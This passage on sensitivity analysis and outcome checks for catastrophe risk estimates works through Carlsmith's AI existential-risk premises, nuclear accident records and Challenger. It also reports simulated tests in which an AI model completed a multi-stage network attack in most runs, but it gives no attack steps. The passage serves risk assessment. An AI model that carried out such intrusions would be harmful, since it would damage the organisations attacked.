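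The tests also fit some steps badly. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so they assumed that an AI system's hacking score gives some indication of its social engineering skill. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought benchmarks were better evidence that a capability exists than of how likely it is to be used or how much harm it would do. Once an AI system can solve every task in a test, the branch probability stays at its highest value, however much AI improves afterwards.

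Updating the mapping from test scores to probabilities requires data on outcomes. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's estimates with uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI system's help. Suppose the experts' distribution for a step at a given test score is Beta(4, 6), with a mean of 40%. If 14 out of 20 novices complete the step with help from an AI system at that score, the distribution becomes Beta(18, 12), with a mean of 60%. An analyst who doubts that the volunteers resemble criminals could count each one as half a trial, which gives Beta(11, 9) and a mean of 55%.

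Touzet and colleagues want developers to keep updating their risk models with incidents, evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The workshop participants did not agree on how often to do this, but most thought a fixed timetable was not enough. They suggested reviewing a risk model when a much more capable AI system is released, a new kind of attack appears, or a core assumption fails. To notice a failed assumption, the analyst needs a written record of the assumptions behind each branch and the evidence for them.

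## Measuring how far the result depends on the inputs

A written record of assumptions lets an analyst notice when one fails. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when the inputs or the structure change, so it shows in advance which failures would matter. An analyst can do the simplest tests with a calculator, but the most thorough ones require a simulation and a set of alternative priors.

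### One input at a time

In a chain of steps that must all happen, the result *P* is the product of the branch probabilities. If one of them, *p*<sub>i</sub>, changes and the others stay fixed,

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial p_i} = \frac{P}{p_i}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{\partial P / P}{\partial p_i / p_i} = 1.$$

The second quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in the result for each 1% change in the input. It equals 1 for every step, so raising any factor by a tenth of its value raises the product by a tenth. But a shift of ten percentage points changes the result more at the less likely step, because it is a quarter of 40% and only about a tenth of 95%.

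The table shows two versions of the test on Carlsmith's tree, which gives an estimate of 5.1%. The first adds ten percentage points to a single credence. The second replaces that credence with the lowest and then the highest answer from his reviewers, treating "over 99%" as 99% and "under 1%" as 1%.

| Premise | Credence | Result with ten points more | Result at reviewers' lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
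| 1. Systems become possible | 65% | 5.9% | 0.8% to 7.8% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 5.8% | 1.3% to 5.8% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 6.4% | 0.01% to 10.3% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 5.9% | 0.8% to 7.5% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 6.4% | 0.1% to 12.2% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% (capped at 100%) | 2.7% to 5.3% |

The last column is more useful because it reflects how much people disagree about each premise. Premises 3 and 5 could each double the result or bring it close to zero, while premises 2 and 6 could hardly raise it.

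Making an already likely step more likely can raise the total only slightly. To save their experts' time, Murray and colleagues therefore don't ask how AI would change a step that succeeds at least 85% of the time without it. Even if AI made the step certain, the total would be multiplied by at most 1/0.85 = 1.18. This is sensible for one step, but five such steps could together multiply the total by up to 2.25.

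Testing inputs separately misses this kind of combined effect. The six increases in the third column add up to about 5.1 points, which suggests a total of 10.2% if all six credences rose. The actual total is 12.7%, because each increase magnifies the others. The elasticity of 1 also applies only to a single chain. If a second, independent route is equally likely, raising one premise by a tenth raises the total risk by only about a twentieth.

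These tests identify the errors that would matter, but someone still has to notice them. Murray and colleagues tested whether one of their expert reviewers would notice errors by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and he worked in a field with many past cases.

### All inputs together

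Adding ten points to all six of Carlsmith's credences, with a cap of 100%, gives

$$0.75 \times 0.90 \times 0.50 \times 0.75 \times 0.50 \times 1.00 = 12.7\%,$$

and subtracting ten points from each gives

$$0.55 \times 0.70 \times 0.30 \times 0.55 \times 0.30 \times 0.85 = 1.6\%.$$

Equal shifts in percentage points work poorly near 0% and 100%. Here the upward shift makes premise 6 certain, although no reviewer went above 98%, and a downward shift would turn a 5% probability negative. Henrion (1987), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, argues that treating vagueness as uniform in log odds is more reasonable. An analyst can do this by doubling or halving the odds at every step.

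Doubling the odds turns a probability *p* into 2*p*/(1 + *p*), and halving them turns it into *p*/(2 − *p*). Doubling the odds on every premise multiplies Carlsmith's credences by 1.21, 1.11, 1.43, 1.21, 1.43 and 1.03, which raises the result by a factor of 3.4, to 17.6%. Halving them multiplies the result by 0.17, which lowers it to 0.9%. These are the totals given earlier for panels that lean high or low on every premise.

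The range widens as the chain gets longer. In the next table, every step has a probability of 50%. Doubling the odds raises that to 67%, and halving them lowers it to 33%.

| Number of steps | Odds halved | Original | Odds doubled | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 67% | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 12.5% | 29.6% | 8 |
| 6 | 0.14% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 64 |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 0.098% | 1.7% | 1,024 |

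The range therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst has divided the problem. Carlsmith's six premises give a high result about 20 times the low one. Merging the same beliefs into the three steps used earlier (65%, 21% and 38%) gives a range of 1.3% to 14.9%, a factor of 11. Expressing them as a single probability of 5.1% gives 2.6% to 9.8%, a factor of less than four. Before comparing two published trees on this test, a reader should check that they have a similar number of steps.

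Moving every credence in the same direction also does not show how likely such an error is. If each credence were equally likely to be ten points too low or ten points too high, independently of the others, there would be 64 equally likely combinations. One gives 12.7%, one gives 1.6%, and 40 give between 3% and 7%. The extremes are more plausible if the errors are correlated.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

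Global methods vary all the inputs at once, across the full distributions that the analyst has given them. The most common measure, the Sobol index, is the share of the result's variance that comes from one input alone:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[P \mid p_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(P)}.$$

To calculate the numerator, the analyst fixes *p*<sub>i</sub> at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and then sees how much that average varies as *p*<sub>i</sub> changes. For a product of independent factors the index has a simple form. Let *c*<sub>i</sub> be the standard deviation of factor *i* divided by its mean. Then

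$$S_i = \frac{c_i^2}{(1 + c_1^2)(1 + c_2^2) \cdots (1 + c_n^2) - 1}.$$

With the medium-width Beta distributions (parameters summing to 10) used earlier for Carlsmith's tree, premises 3 and 5 each account for 29.6% of the variance. Premises 1 and 4 account for 10.6% each, premise 2 for 4.9% and premise 6 for 1.0%. These shares add up to 86.5% before rounding, and the remaining 13.5% comes from interactions, because a high probability for one premise increases the effect of a high probability for another. If research established the right probability for premise 3, the variance would fall by about 30% on average.

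An input can matter through interactions even if it has no effect alone. In one test case in *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016), an input has a Sobol index of zero, but 24.4% of the variance comes from its interactions with other inputs. Analysts should therefore also report the total index, which includes interactions. For premise 3 the total index is 38%. The 2016 paper also shows that one input can matter more at the low end of the results and another at the high end, so a ranking based on variance may mislead someone who cares mainly about the worst cases.

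*Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) points out two more limits of Sobol indices: they treat variance as a sufficient description of the spread, and they require independent inputs. Borgonovo's delta avoids the first by comparing whole distributions. If *f*(*y*) is the distribution of the result and *f*(*y* | *p*<sub>i</sub>) is its distribution once *p*<sub>i</sub> is known, then

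$$\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, E\left[\int \big| f(y) - f(y \mid p_i) \big| \, dy\right].$$

This is the average share of the probability that has to move when the analyst learns *p*<sub>i</sub>. In the earlier example of two steps at 20% or 80%, the product is 4% a quarter of the time, 16% half of the time and 64% a quarter of the time. If the analyst learns that the first step's probability is 20%, the chance of a 4% product rises from a quarter to a half and the chance of a 64% product falls from a quarter to zero, so a quarter of the probability moves. The same share moves if the first step's probability is 80%, and the second step works the same way, so delta is 0.25 for each step. The two deltas add up to 0.5; unlike shares of variance, deltas need not add up to 1.

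*A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) notes that delta is the same for the risk and for its logarithm. This is convenient for estimates that span several orders of magnitude. According to that review, delta assumes independent inputs, but according to the study of laser cavities it does not. The study seems right, since the formula uses only distributions that exist whether or not the inputs are independent. But an input with no influence of its own can have a high delta if it is correlated with an influential one.

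Murray and colleagues calculated deltas for the four factors in their nine models of cyberattacks (attackers, attempts, probability of success and damage). No single factor was enough to explain the spread in total risk in any of the models. This means that studying just one factor would leave much of the uncertainty in place, though it does not quite establish their conclusion that all four contribute similarly. Most of the distributions came from experts simulated with a language model, so the deltas may differ from those that human experts' estimates would have produced.

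### Dividing up a change

An analyst may instead want to know which factor was responsible for a change in the risk. Shapley attribution, a method from cooperative game theory, measures this by changing the factors one after another and averaging each factor's effect over every possible order.

The order in which the analyst changes the inputs matters if the change is measured in dollars. In the earlier example of a cyberattack, a new AI model doubled the number of attempts and raised the success rate from 5% to 8%, which increased the expected damage from $20 million to $64 million a year. If the attempts change first, they add $20 million and the success rate adds $24 million. If the success rate changes first, it adds $12 million and the attempts add $32 million. The averages over the two orders are $26 million for the attempts and $18 million for the success rate.

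The order stops mattering if the analyst uses the logarithm of the damage, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The attribution for each factor is then just its log ratio,

$$\phi_i = \ln \frac{\text{new value of factor } i}{\text{old value of factor } i}.$$

That gives ln 2 = 0.69 (60% of the total) for the attempts and ln 1.6 = 0.47 (40%) for the success rate.

The same calculation can show where two sets of estimates differ most. The superforecasters' median answers to Carlsmith's six premises multiply to about 0.2%, far below his 5.1%. If the difference at each premise is measured as the logarithm of their median divided by his credence, premise 5 accounts for 45% of the total absolute difference, premise 4 for 21% and premise 6 for 19%. The other three premises account for the remaining 15%, and on those the superforecasters' medians were higher than his credences. A debate between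 the two sides should therefore start with premise 5, which concerns whether people could stop a failure from spreading.

Murray and colleagues used log ratios to examine how AI changed the risk in their nine models. None of the four factors was the largest contributor in every model, and a factor that raised the risk most in one model could lower it in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts explained this partly by the greater chance of police detection and by attackers' lack of infrastructure.

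These percentages don't show how large the overall change was. If AI doubled the number of attempts and halved the damage from each success, the risk would stay the same, but the two factors would still score +50% and −50%. The percentages also don't show which input is most uncertain, because a factor can change a lot even when everyone agrees on the size of the change.

### How narrower intervals reversed a result

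In two of SaferAI's nine models, which cover espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the best AI of late 2025. According to Murray and colleagues, this happened because the simulated experts' estimates allowed for current AI tools misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down, and because small reductions in several factors multiply. If four factors each fall by 5%, the total falls by about 19%.

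The other reason has nothing to do with AI's effect on attackers. The baseline estimates often had wide, lopsided ranges, and the simulated experts often replaced these with narrower and more symmetric ones. This lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, as the PERT formula shows. Suppose the baseline damage from an attack has a minimum of $0.2 million, a best guess of $1 million and a maximum of $7.8 million. Its mean is

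$$\frac{0.2 + 4 \times 1 + 7.8}{6} = \$2.0 \text{ million}.$$

Now suppose an expert thinks AI will increase the damage and raises the best guess to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.6 million to $1.8 million. The mean becomes

$$\frac{0.6 + 4 \times 1.2 + 1.8}{6} = \$1.2 \text{ million}.$$

The expert expected AI to make a typical attack 20% more damaging, but the model's estimate is a 40% decrease in damage. The shape of a prior can therefore reverse a conclusion. Varying only the best guesses would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the ranges around them.

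One way to check whether a fall in risk comes from the width of the intervals is to stretch the baseline range in proportion to the new best guess. In this example, the range becomes $0.24 million to $9.36 million, and the mean rises by 20% to $2.4 million. If the fall disappears under this test, the width caused it, but if it remains, the experts' doubts about AI tools may be the cause.

### A set of priors instead of one

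Robust Bayesian analysis applies the same idea to the whole prior. The analyst chooses a set of priors that a reasonable person could defend, updates each one on the same evidence, and reports the lowest and highest results. *Local and global robustness in conjugate Bayesian analysis* (2015) recommends starting from a base prior and a plausible class of changes to it. If an expert is confident about one feature, such as the median, every prior in the set should keep that feature.

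Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, show why a single prior can mislead. Their example concerns a system with four identical components and a record of 36 failures. In 35 of these only one component failed, in one case two failed together, and three or four never did. The analyst wants to know what fraction of failures would disable all four. By the Beta rule used earlier, a prior with mean *t* and the weight of *s* observations gives an updated mean of

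$$\frac{0 + st}{36 + s}.$$

A prior based on expert opinion, with a mean of 0.5% and the weight of 10 observations, gives an estimate of 0.1%. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance give about 1.3% and 2.5%. All three estimates use the same evidence, but the highest is 23 times the lowest. Troffaes and colleagues call this variation "somewhat alarming".

Their solution is to let the weight of the prior vary between 1 and 10 observations. To set the upper limit, they suggest asking the analyst how many single failures in a row it would take to halve the highest plausible probability of a multiple failure, which here is 10. The lower limit is the number of multiple failures in a row that would halve the lowest plausible probability of a single failure, which here is 1. With the expert's mean of 0.5%, the estimate ranges from 0.014% to 0.11%.

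This range leaves out the 1.3% and 2.5% that the other two priors gave. A robust analysis covers only the priors in the chosen set. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) warns that the shape of the set strongly affects how the results change when data contradict the prior. Readers should therefore check which opinions the set excludes before trusting the upper limit of the range.

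More data can narrow the range quickly. In another example from Troffaes and colleagues, with made-up but realistic numbers, two power lines supply a group of customers. Based on national figures alone, the estimated rate of double failures ranges from about 0.03 to 0.18 a year. When the estimate also includes a 12-year record with 11 failures, three of them double, the range becomes 0.19 to 0.24.

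For a tree without any data, a robust analysis can be very simple. The tree's estimate is a product of probabilities, so it is lowest when they are all at their lowest and highest when they are all at their highest. If a defensible set of priors includes all mean probabilities within ten percentage points of Carlsmith's, and errors in the steps are independent, the robust range is 1.6% to 12.7%. *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses* (2017) suggests that every Bayesian analysis with potentially serious consequences should vary both the prior and the assumed link between evidence and hypothesis. That seems a reasonable standard for estimates of catastrophe, provided the report also gives a central figure, because a range alone doesn't show which values are more plausible.

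### Chains in which errors shrink

Henrion reached a more reassuring conclusion about long chains while building a network to diagnose root damage in apple trees. Each link in the network gives the probability of an event *y* if an earlier event *x* happens, and another probability if it doesn't. An error in the probability of *x* changes the probability of *y* by that error multiplied by

$$P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid \text{not } x).$$

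This difference is smaller than 1 unless *x* completely determines the outcome, so every uncertain link reduces the error. The differences multiply along a chain of links. Henrion gives the example of late pruning, which can cause late growth, which can lead to cold stress in the orchard and then in a particular tree. An error about the pruning has little effect on the final diagnosis.

Scenario trees follow the same formula, with *P*(*y* | not *x*) equal to zero because a later step cannot happen without the earlier ones. The difference is in the *relative* error. Compare two chains that each start with a 50% event followed by three links:

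| Type of chain | Result if the start is 50% | Result if the start is 60% | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: each link 90% if the previous event happened, 20% if not | 61.0% | 64.4% | 3.4 | 6% |
| Scenario tree: each link 90% if the previous event happened, 0% if not | 36.5% | 43.7% | 7.3 | 20% |

In the chain of evidence, the final event can happen without the first, so an error in the first event's probability changes the final probability little. The 20% error in the scenario tree's starting probability produces a 20% error in the result. Measured in percentage points, the error shrinks along the tree, so a ten-point error in Carlsmith's premise 1 changes the total by only 0.8 points. For catastrophes, though, the relative error is usually the one that matters, because moving from 0.2% to 2% adds less than two points to a risk but multiplies the expected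 losses by ten.

Henrion also found an exception to his result when strong pieces of evidence conflict. In one case, the weather records made cold stress in the region 95% likely, but nobody had reported any. The expert put the probability of no reports at 2.5% if there had been cold stress and 95% if there had not, which lowered the chance of cold stress to 33%. If the 2.5% had been 10%, the chance would have been 67%, so an error of 7.5 percentage points in one input would have changed the answer by 33 points, or 4.4 times as much. An analyst who has strong reasons to think an AI system is dangerous, and then sees it pass a safety test, would face the same problem, because the conclusion would depend heavily on the small probability that a dangerous system passes.

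### Whether the decision changes

The best choice can stay the same even when a risk estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Suppose one safeguard would halve the probability of Carlsmith's premise 4, and another would cut the probability of premise 5 by 30%, with no effect on the other premises. Whatever the six credences are, the first removes half of the total risk and the second removes 30% of it, so the first is better whether the total is 0.9% or 17.6%. To rank the two, an analyst needs good evidence about how well each one works but does not need to settle the total.

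Deciding whether to buy a safeguard requires an estimate of the total risk. Suppose a safeguard would halve the probability of premise 4, and therefore the total risk, and costs as much as society would pay to remove one percentage point of risk. It is worth buying only if the total exceeds 2%. Carlsmith's 5.1% is above that threshold, but lowering every step by ten percentage points (1.6%) or halving the odds (0.9%) puts the estimate below it. The analyst can concentrate on whether the risk is above 2%, since the difference between 5% and 15% would not change the decision.

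The ranking of safeguards can also change if they act on different routes to catastrophe. If a separate route has a 4% probability, halving that probability removes about 2 percentage points of risk. Halving the probability of Carlsmith's route removes 2.6 points at his own credences, but only 0.4 with halved odds.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the models can help people set priorities and judge the direction of a change. This is good advice when the same error affects both sides of a comparison. For example, if experts assume half the true number of attackers both with and without AI, the ratio between the two risks is still correct. But the problem with the intervals mainly affected the estimates with AI. In two models, it helped turn an increase in risk into a decrease or make a real decrease look larger, so relative results need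 to be tested separately.

### A minimum set of tests to publish

Anyone who publishes a scenario-tree estimate could report a few tests in one short table. For Carlsmith's tree it would look like this:

| Test | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Move one credence at a time across the reviewers' answers | 0.01% to 12.2% | Errors at several steps |
| Halve or double the odds at every step | 0.9% to 17.6% | How likely such errors are |
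| Calculate each input's share of the variance | Premises 3 and 5: 30% each | Mistakes in the distributions themselves |
| Treat each credence as a mode instead of a mean (Beta parameters summing to 12) | 4.5% | Errors in the best guesses |
| Find the break-even risk for a decision | 2% in the safeguard example | Effects on other decisions |

None of these tests covers the pooling rule, the correlation between inputs or the structure of the tree, so the analyst should also rerun the estimate with at least one alternative for each. The choice of experts needs a test as well. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports a median risk of 9.15% based on the reviewers' answers to the separate premises, but this leaves out a few reviewers who were reluctant to accept the six steps. The median of the twelve reviewers' overall estimates was about 2.8%.

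## Checking tree estimates against outcomes and allowing for a flawed model

A tree can pass every sensitivity test and still be wrong, so the best check is to compare its estimate with what happens. This is impossible for most catastrophes, but it is partly possible for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, because engineers estimated the chance of disaster before disasters occurred.

### Core melts and the 1975 estimate

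The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. Its upper bound for that rate was six times as high. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis said it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

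*How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) compares estimates of this kind with the worldwide record of ten core melts in about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011. The last column below multiplies each estimated frequency by those reactor-years to give the expected number of core melts.

| Source | One core melt per | Core melts in 14,500 reactor-years |
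|---|---|---|
| 1975 study, central estimate | 20,000 reactor-years | 0.7 expected |
| 1975 study, upper bound | 3,300 reactor-years | 4.4 expected |
| NRC study of five reactors, 1990 | 11,200 reactor-years | 1.3 expected |
| EPRI figure for the US, 2008 | 50,000 reactor-years | 0.3 expected |
| Worldwide record | 1,450 reactor-years | 10 observed |

The observed frequency is about 14 times the 1975 central estimate. Even at the study's upper bound, the chance of ten or more independent melts is only about 1.4%. This supports the Lewis group's criticism of the error bounds.

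The comparison is partly unfair, though. The 1975 study examined American pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors, and only three of the ten accidents on the list involved those types. Five of the ten happened before 1970, some of them in experimental reactors.

Even the number of accidents is debatable. Three reactors melted at Fukushima in 2011, but Escobar Rangel and Lévêque count them as one event. Soon after Fukushima, an engineer and an economist claimed in a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in Europe within 30 years was certain. They divided four destroyed reactors (one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years to get 1.22. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque object that a probability cannot exceed 1. The 1.22 is an expected number of accidents, which implies a 70% chance of at least one (1 − e<sup>−1.22</sup>).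 If Fukushima counts as one accident, the chance falls to 46%.

### Whether old accidents count against today's reactors

Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, report that there is still no agreement on the probability of a nuclear accident. For a fleet of 400 reactors, past events suggest one major accident every 25 years, while safety assessments suggest one every 2,500 years.

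Some specialists think accident counts are the wrong evidence. Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, argued that dividing accidents by years treats all reactors as exchangeable, with the same accident rate whatever their design or age. He was then an NRC commissioner and had co-written the 1981 paper on valves with a shared failure rate. He drew an analogy with the US presidency, where assassins killed four presidents in 211 years, a rate of 1.9% a year, but he denies that a modern president faces that risk.

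American water-cooled reactors had one core melt in 3,839 reactor-years. Apostolakis calculates a mean of 2.6 melts per 10,000 reactor-years from this record, with a 90% range from 0.14 to 7.8. Risk assessments, mostly done after 2005, give an average of 0.47 per 10,000 reactor-years for 61 American reactors. He prefers the assessments because operators and regulators changed training, equipment and emergency planning after Three Mile Island. The NRC makes the same argument in its guide to accident statistics, and adds that the risk depends heavily on each plant's design and operation.

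These are good reasons not to apply the historical average to a reactor running today, but they are not evidence that 0.47 is right. The industry responds to every accident with improvements, so someone could use the same argument to excuse any estimate, however many accidents followed it.

The NRC also says that risk assessments do not predict the future, and that an accident by an unlikely route would not necessarily prove an assessment wrong. That is fair for a single accident, but an estimated frequency implies how many accidents to expect over time. A hundred reactors would have a core melt about every 210 years at the assessments' average rate, and about every 38 years at the historical rate. Even with no core melts, the hundred reactors would have to run for about 108 years before their record favoured the lower rate by ten to one.

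A compromise is to let the accident rate change over time. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted four models to the same list of accidents and calculated how much Fukushima raised each model's estimate.

| Model | Melts per 100,000 reactor-years, data to 2010 | With 2011 included | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 62 | 67 | 1.08 |
| Constant rate, with a prior from the 1990 NRC study | 41 | 44 | 1.08 |
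| Rate that changes steadily over time | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Recent accidents count for more | 4.4 | 195 | 44 |

In the last model, the weight on past experience shrinks by about 19% each year, so an accident ten years ago counts for 13% as much as a new one. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer this model because their tests rejected the assumption that accidents in different years are independent. But a rate of 195 implies about 0.85 core melts a year among the world's 433 reactors, whereas their list has ten in more than fifty years. Their abstract describes the increase as tenfold, but their results show a 44-fold increase.

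Before Fukushima, the highest of the four estimates was already 64 times the lowest. The record is good evidence that the 1975 study's bounds were too narrow for reactors in general, but it is not enough to determine the risk at a modern plant.

### What the loss of Challenger could show

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that the higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from management.

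Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA analysts estimated the risk of earlier flights by removing engineers' later improvements from their latest risk model. They put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 on the earliest flights, compared with about 1 in 90 on the last ones. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, which fits some of these figures much better than others.

| Risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights | Chance that the first loss comes on flight 25 |
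|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 0.79% |
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 0.80% |

A single event can refute an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand but provide little evidence against one that is wrong by a factor of ten. One accident was enough to discredit management's figure, since the engineers' figure made that outcome nearly 800 times as likely, but it could not distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10.

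The programme lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5%, which appears to support the engineers. But if NASA's later analysis is right, that average combines a much higher early risk with a lower later one. Apostolakis shows why the order of failures matters with an example in which one of five earlier missions failed. The failure rate is 20% whether the failure came first or last, but an astronaut about to fly would care which it was.

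NASA's retrospective figure is also not an independent check, because the later model included hazards that engineers learned about from flights and accidents. The figure mainly shows how much the early estimates left out.

### A sevenfold gap between a tree and a test

Testers can safely rehearse some of the sequences in a scenario tree, which gives far more trials than waiting for disasters. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes common risk thresholds for AI companies, includes two estimates of how often an AI system would complete a multi-stage attack on a company's computer network. The first, 0.084, is the product of judged probabilities for each phase. The second, 0.60, comes from tests in a simulated network, where Anthropic's model Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten runs. The paper treats both as estimates of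 the same quantity and leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question.

With only ten runs, the 95% interval around six successes extends from 26% to 88%. An earlier evaluation of the same system recorded three successes in ten. If the true rate were 0.084, three or more successes would happen about 4.5% of the time. Six or more would happen only about once in 19,000 sets of ten runs, so chance may explain part of the gap but not all of it.

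Anterola and colleagues define each phase probability as conditional on success in the earlier phases, which would make the product exact. But they also say that their model leaves out correlation between phases, so the numbers may not actually be conditional. If they are unconditional, the whole attack can be no more likely to succeed than its least likely phase, which has a probability of 0.50, so even the strongest possible dependence between phases cannot produce 0.60. It could produce 0.50, which fits six successes in ten well, but only if every attack that passed the hardest phase also passed all the others.

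**The phase estimates may have been too low.** The chain has seven uncertain phases with an average probability of about 70%, and that average would need to be 93% for the product to reach 0.60. Anterola and colleagues took the figures from SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, where the hardest phases are different from those in the simulated network. When they varied the probabilities of the two phases that are hardest in the simulated network, the product ranged only from about 0.05 to 0.12. Raising both to 100% would give only 0.15, so the estimates for other phases must also be too low if this is the explanation.

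Part of the reason may be that SaferAI published the estimates in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. Three AI systems released between November 2025 and February 2026 completed none of their 35 runs. If the true rate were the tree's 0.084, that would happen about 5% of the time. The tree's figure was therefore, if anything, a little high for those systems. It is much too low for Mythos Preview, so one fixed set of phase probabilities cannot describe systems that improve this quickly.

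The simulation is an easier test than a real attack because every run starts from the same fixed entry point. If that makes entry certain, the comparable product is 0.084 divided by the entry phase's 0.60, or 0.14. Anterola and colleagues warn that the simulation does not directly measure success in real operations. The score also depends on the computing budget, and it had not levelled off at the largest budget tested. Both figures could be accurate if only one in seven attacks that succeed in the simulation would succeed against a real company.

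Outdated phase estimates and an easier test together seem the most plausible explanation, with correlation contributing less. Testers could check this by recording where each run stops. If runs passed a phase 95% of the time and the tree's estimate was 65%, that estimate would be too low for the simulation. Repeating the runs against active defenders would show how much of the difference remains under more realistic conditions.

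The gap has less effect on the model's estimate of total damage. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a system like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm, using 0.60 for this class of attacker. Substituting 0.084 would lower that only to about $52 billion, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes. They describe all their inputs as illustrative, so neither total is a forecast.

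### Adding the chance that the analysis is wrong

A tree gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the tree itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is not. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the analysis is sound. The disaster must happen either with A true or with A false, so

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A).$$

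Applying the chain rule to each term gives

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate. This is about a thousand times more than the report's own figure adds, so lowering that figure further would have almost no effect on the estimate.

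The correction is more modest for Carlsmith's tree. If there is an 80% chance that the tree is sound, and the risk is 20% if it is not, then

$$P(X) = 0.051 \times 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.20 = 8.1\%.$$

The next table changes only the risk assumed for an unsound analysis.

| Risk if the analysis is unsound | One-in-a-billion report, 99.9% likely to be sound | Carlsmith's 5.1%, 80% likely to be sound |
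|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.1% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 4.3% |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 8.1% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 14.1% |

Doubt about the analysis can lower a moderate estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this, and say that their argument supports raising only extremely small estimates, because almost any alternative figure would be higher.

### How likely a flaw is

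Journal retraction rates are one source of evidence about P(A). Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical research that found about 6 retractions per 100,000 papers, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

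They also split soundness into three parts: an adequate theory (T), an adequate model derived from it (M), and correct calculations (C). If calculation errors are independent of the other two,

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

With illustrative values of 95%, 85% and 99%, this gives the 80% used for Carlsmith's tree.

Theories, models and calculations have all failed in the past. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years using a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Hospital studies suggest that staff miscalculate or otherwise get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. Ord and colleagues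 think it is reasonable to assume that risk analysts get one in a thousand simple calculations wrong.

Small error rates add up in a long argument. One safety analysis of a particle collider took about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of a particular disaster was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated chance of the disaster.

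These error rates are a weak guide to the chance of error in a tree built on expert judgement. The tree's arithmetic is easy to check, and its most likely flaws, a missing route or a misunderstood conditional question, would not normally lead to a retraction. An analyst who has already added a leak term for missing routes should leave those routes out of P(not A) to avoid counting them twice.

### The second guess in the formula

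The obvious objection is that P(X | not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest term to estimate, and that for the Large Hadron Collider people have very little idea what value to give it. Their answer is to turn the formula into a test. Since the first term cannot be negative,

$$P(X) \ge P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

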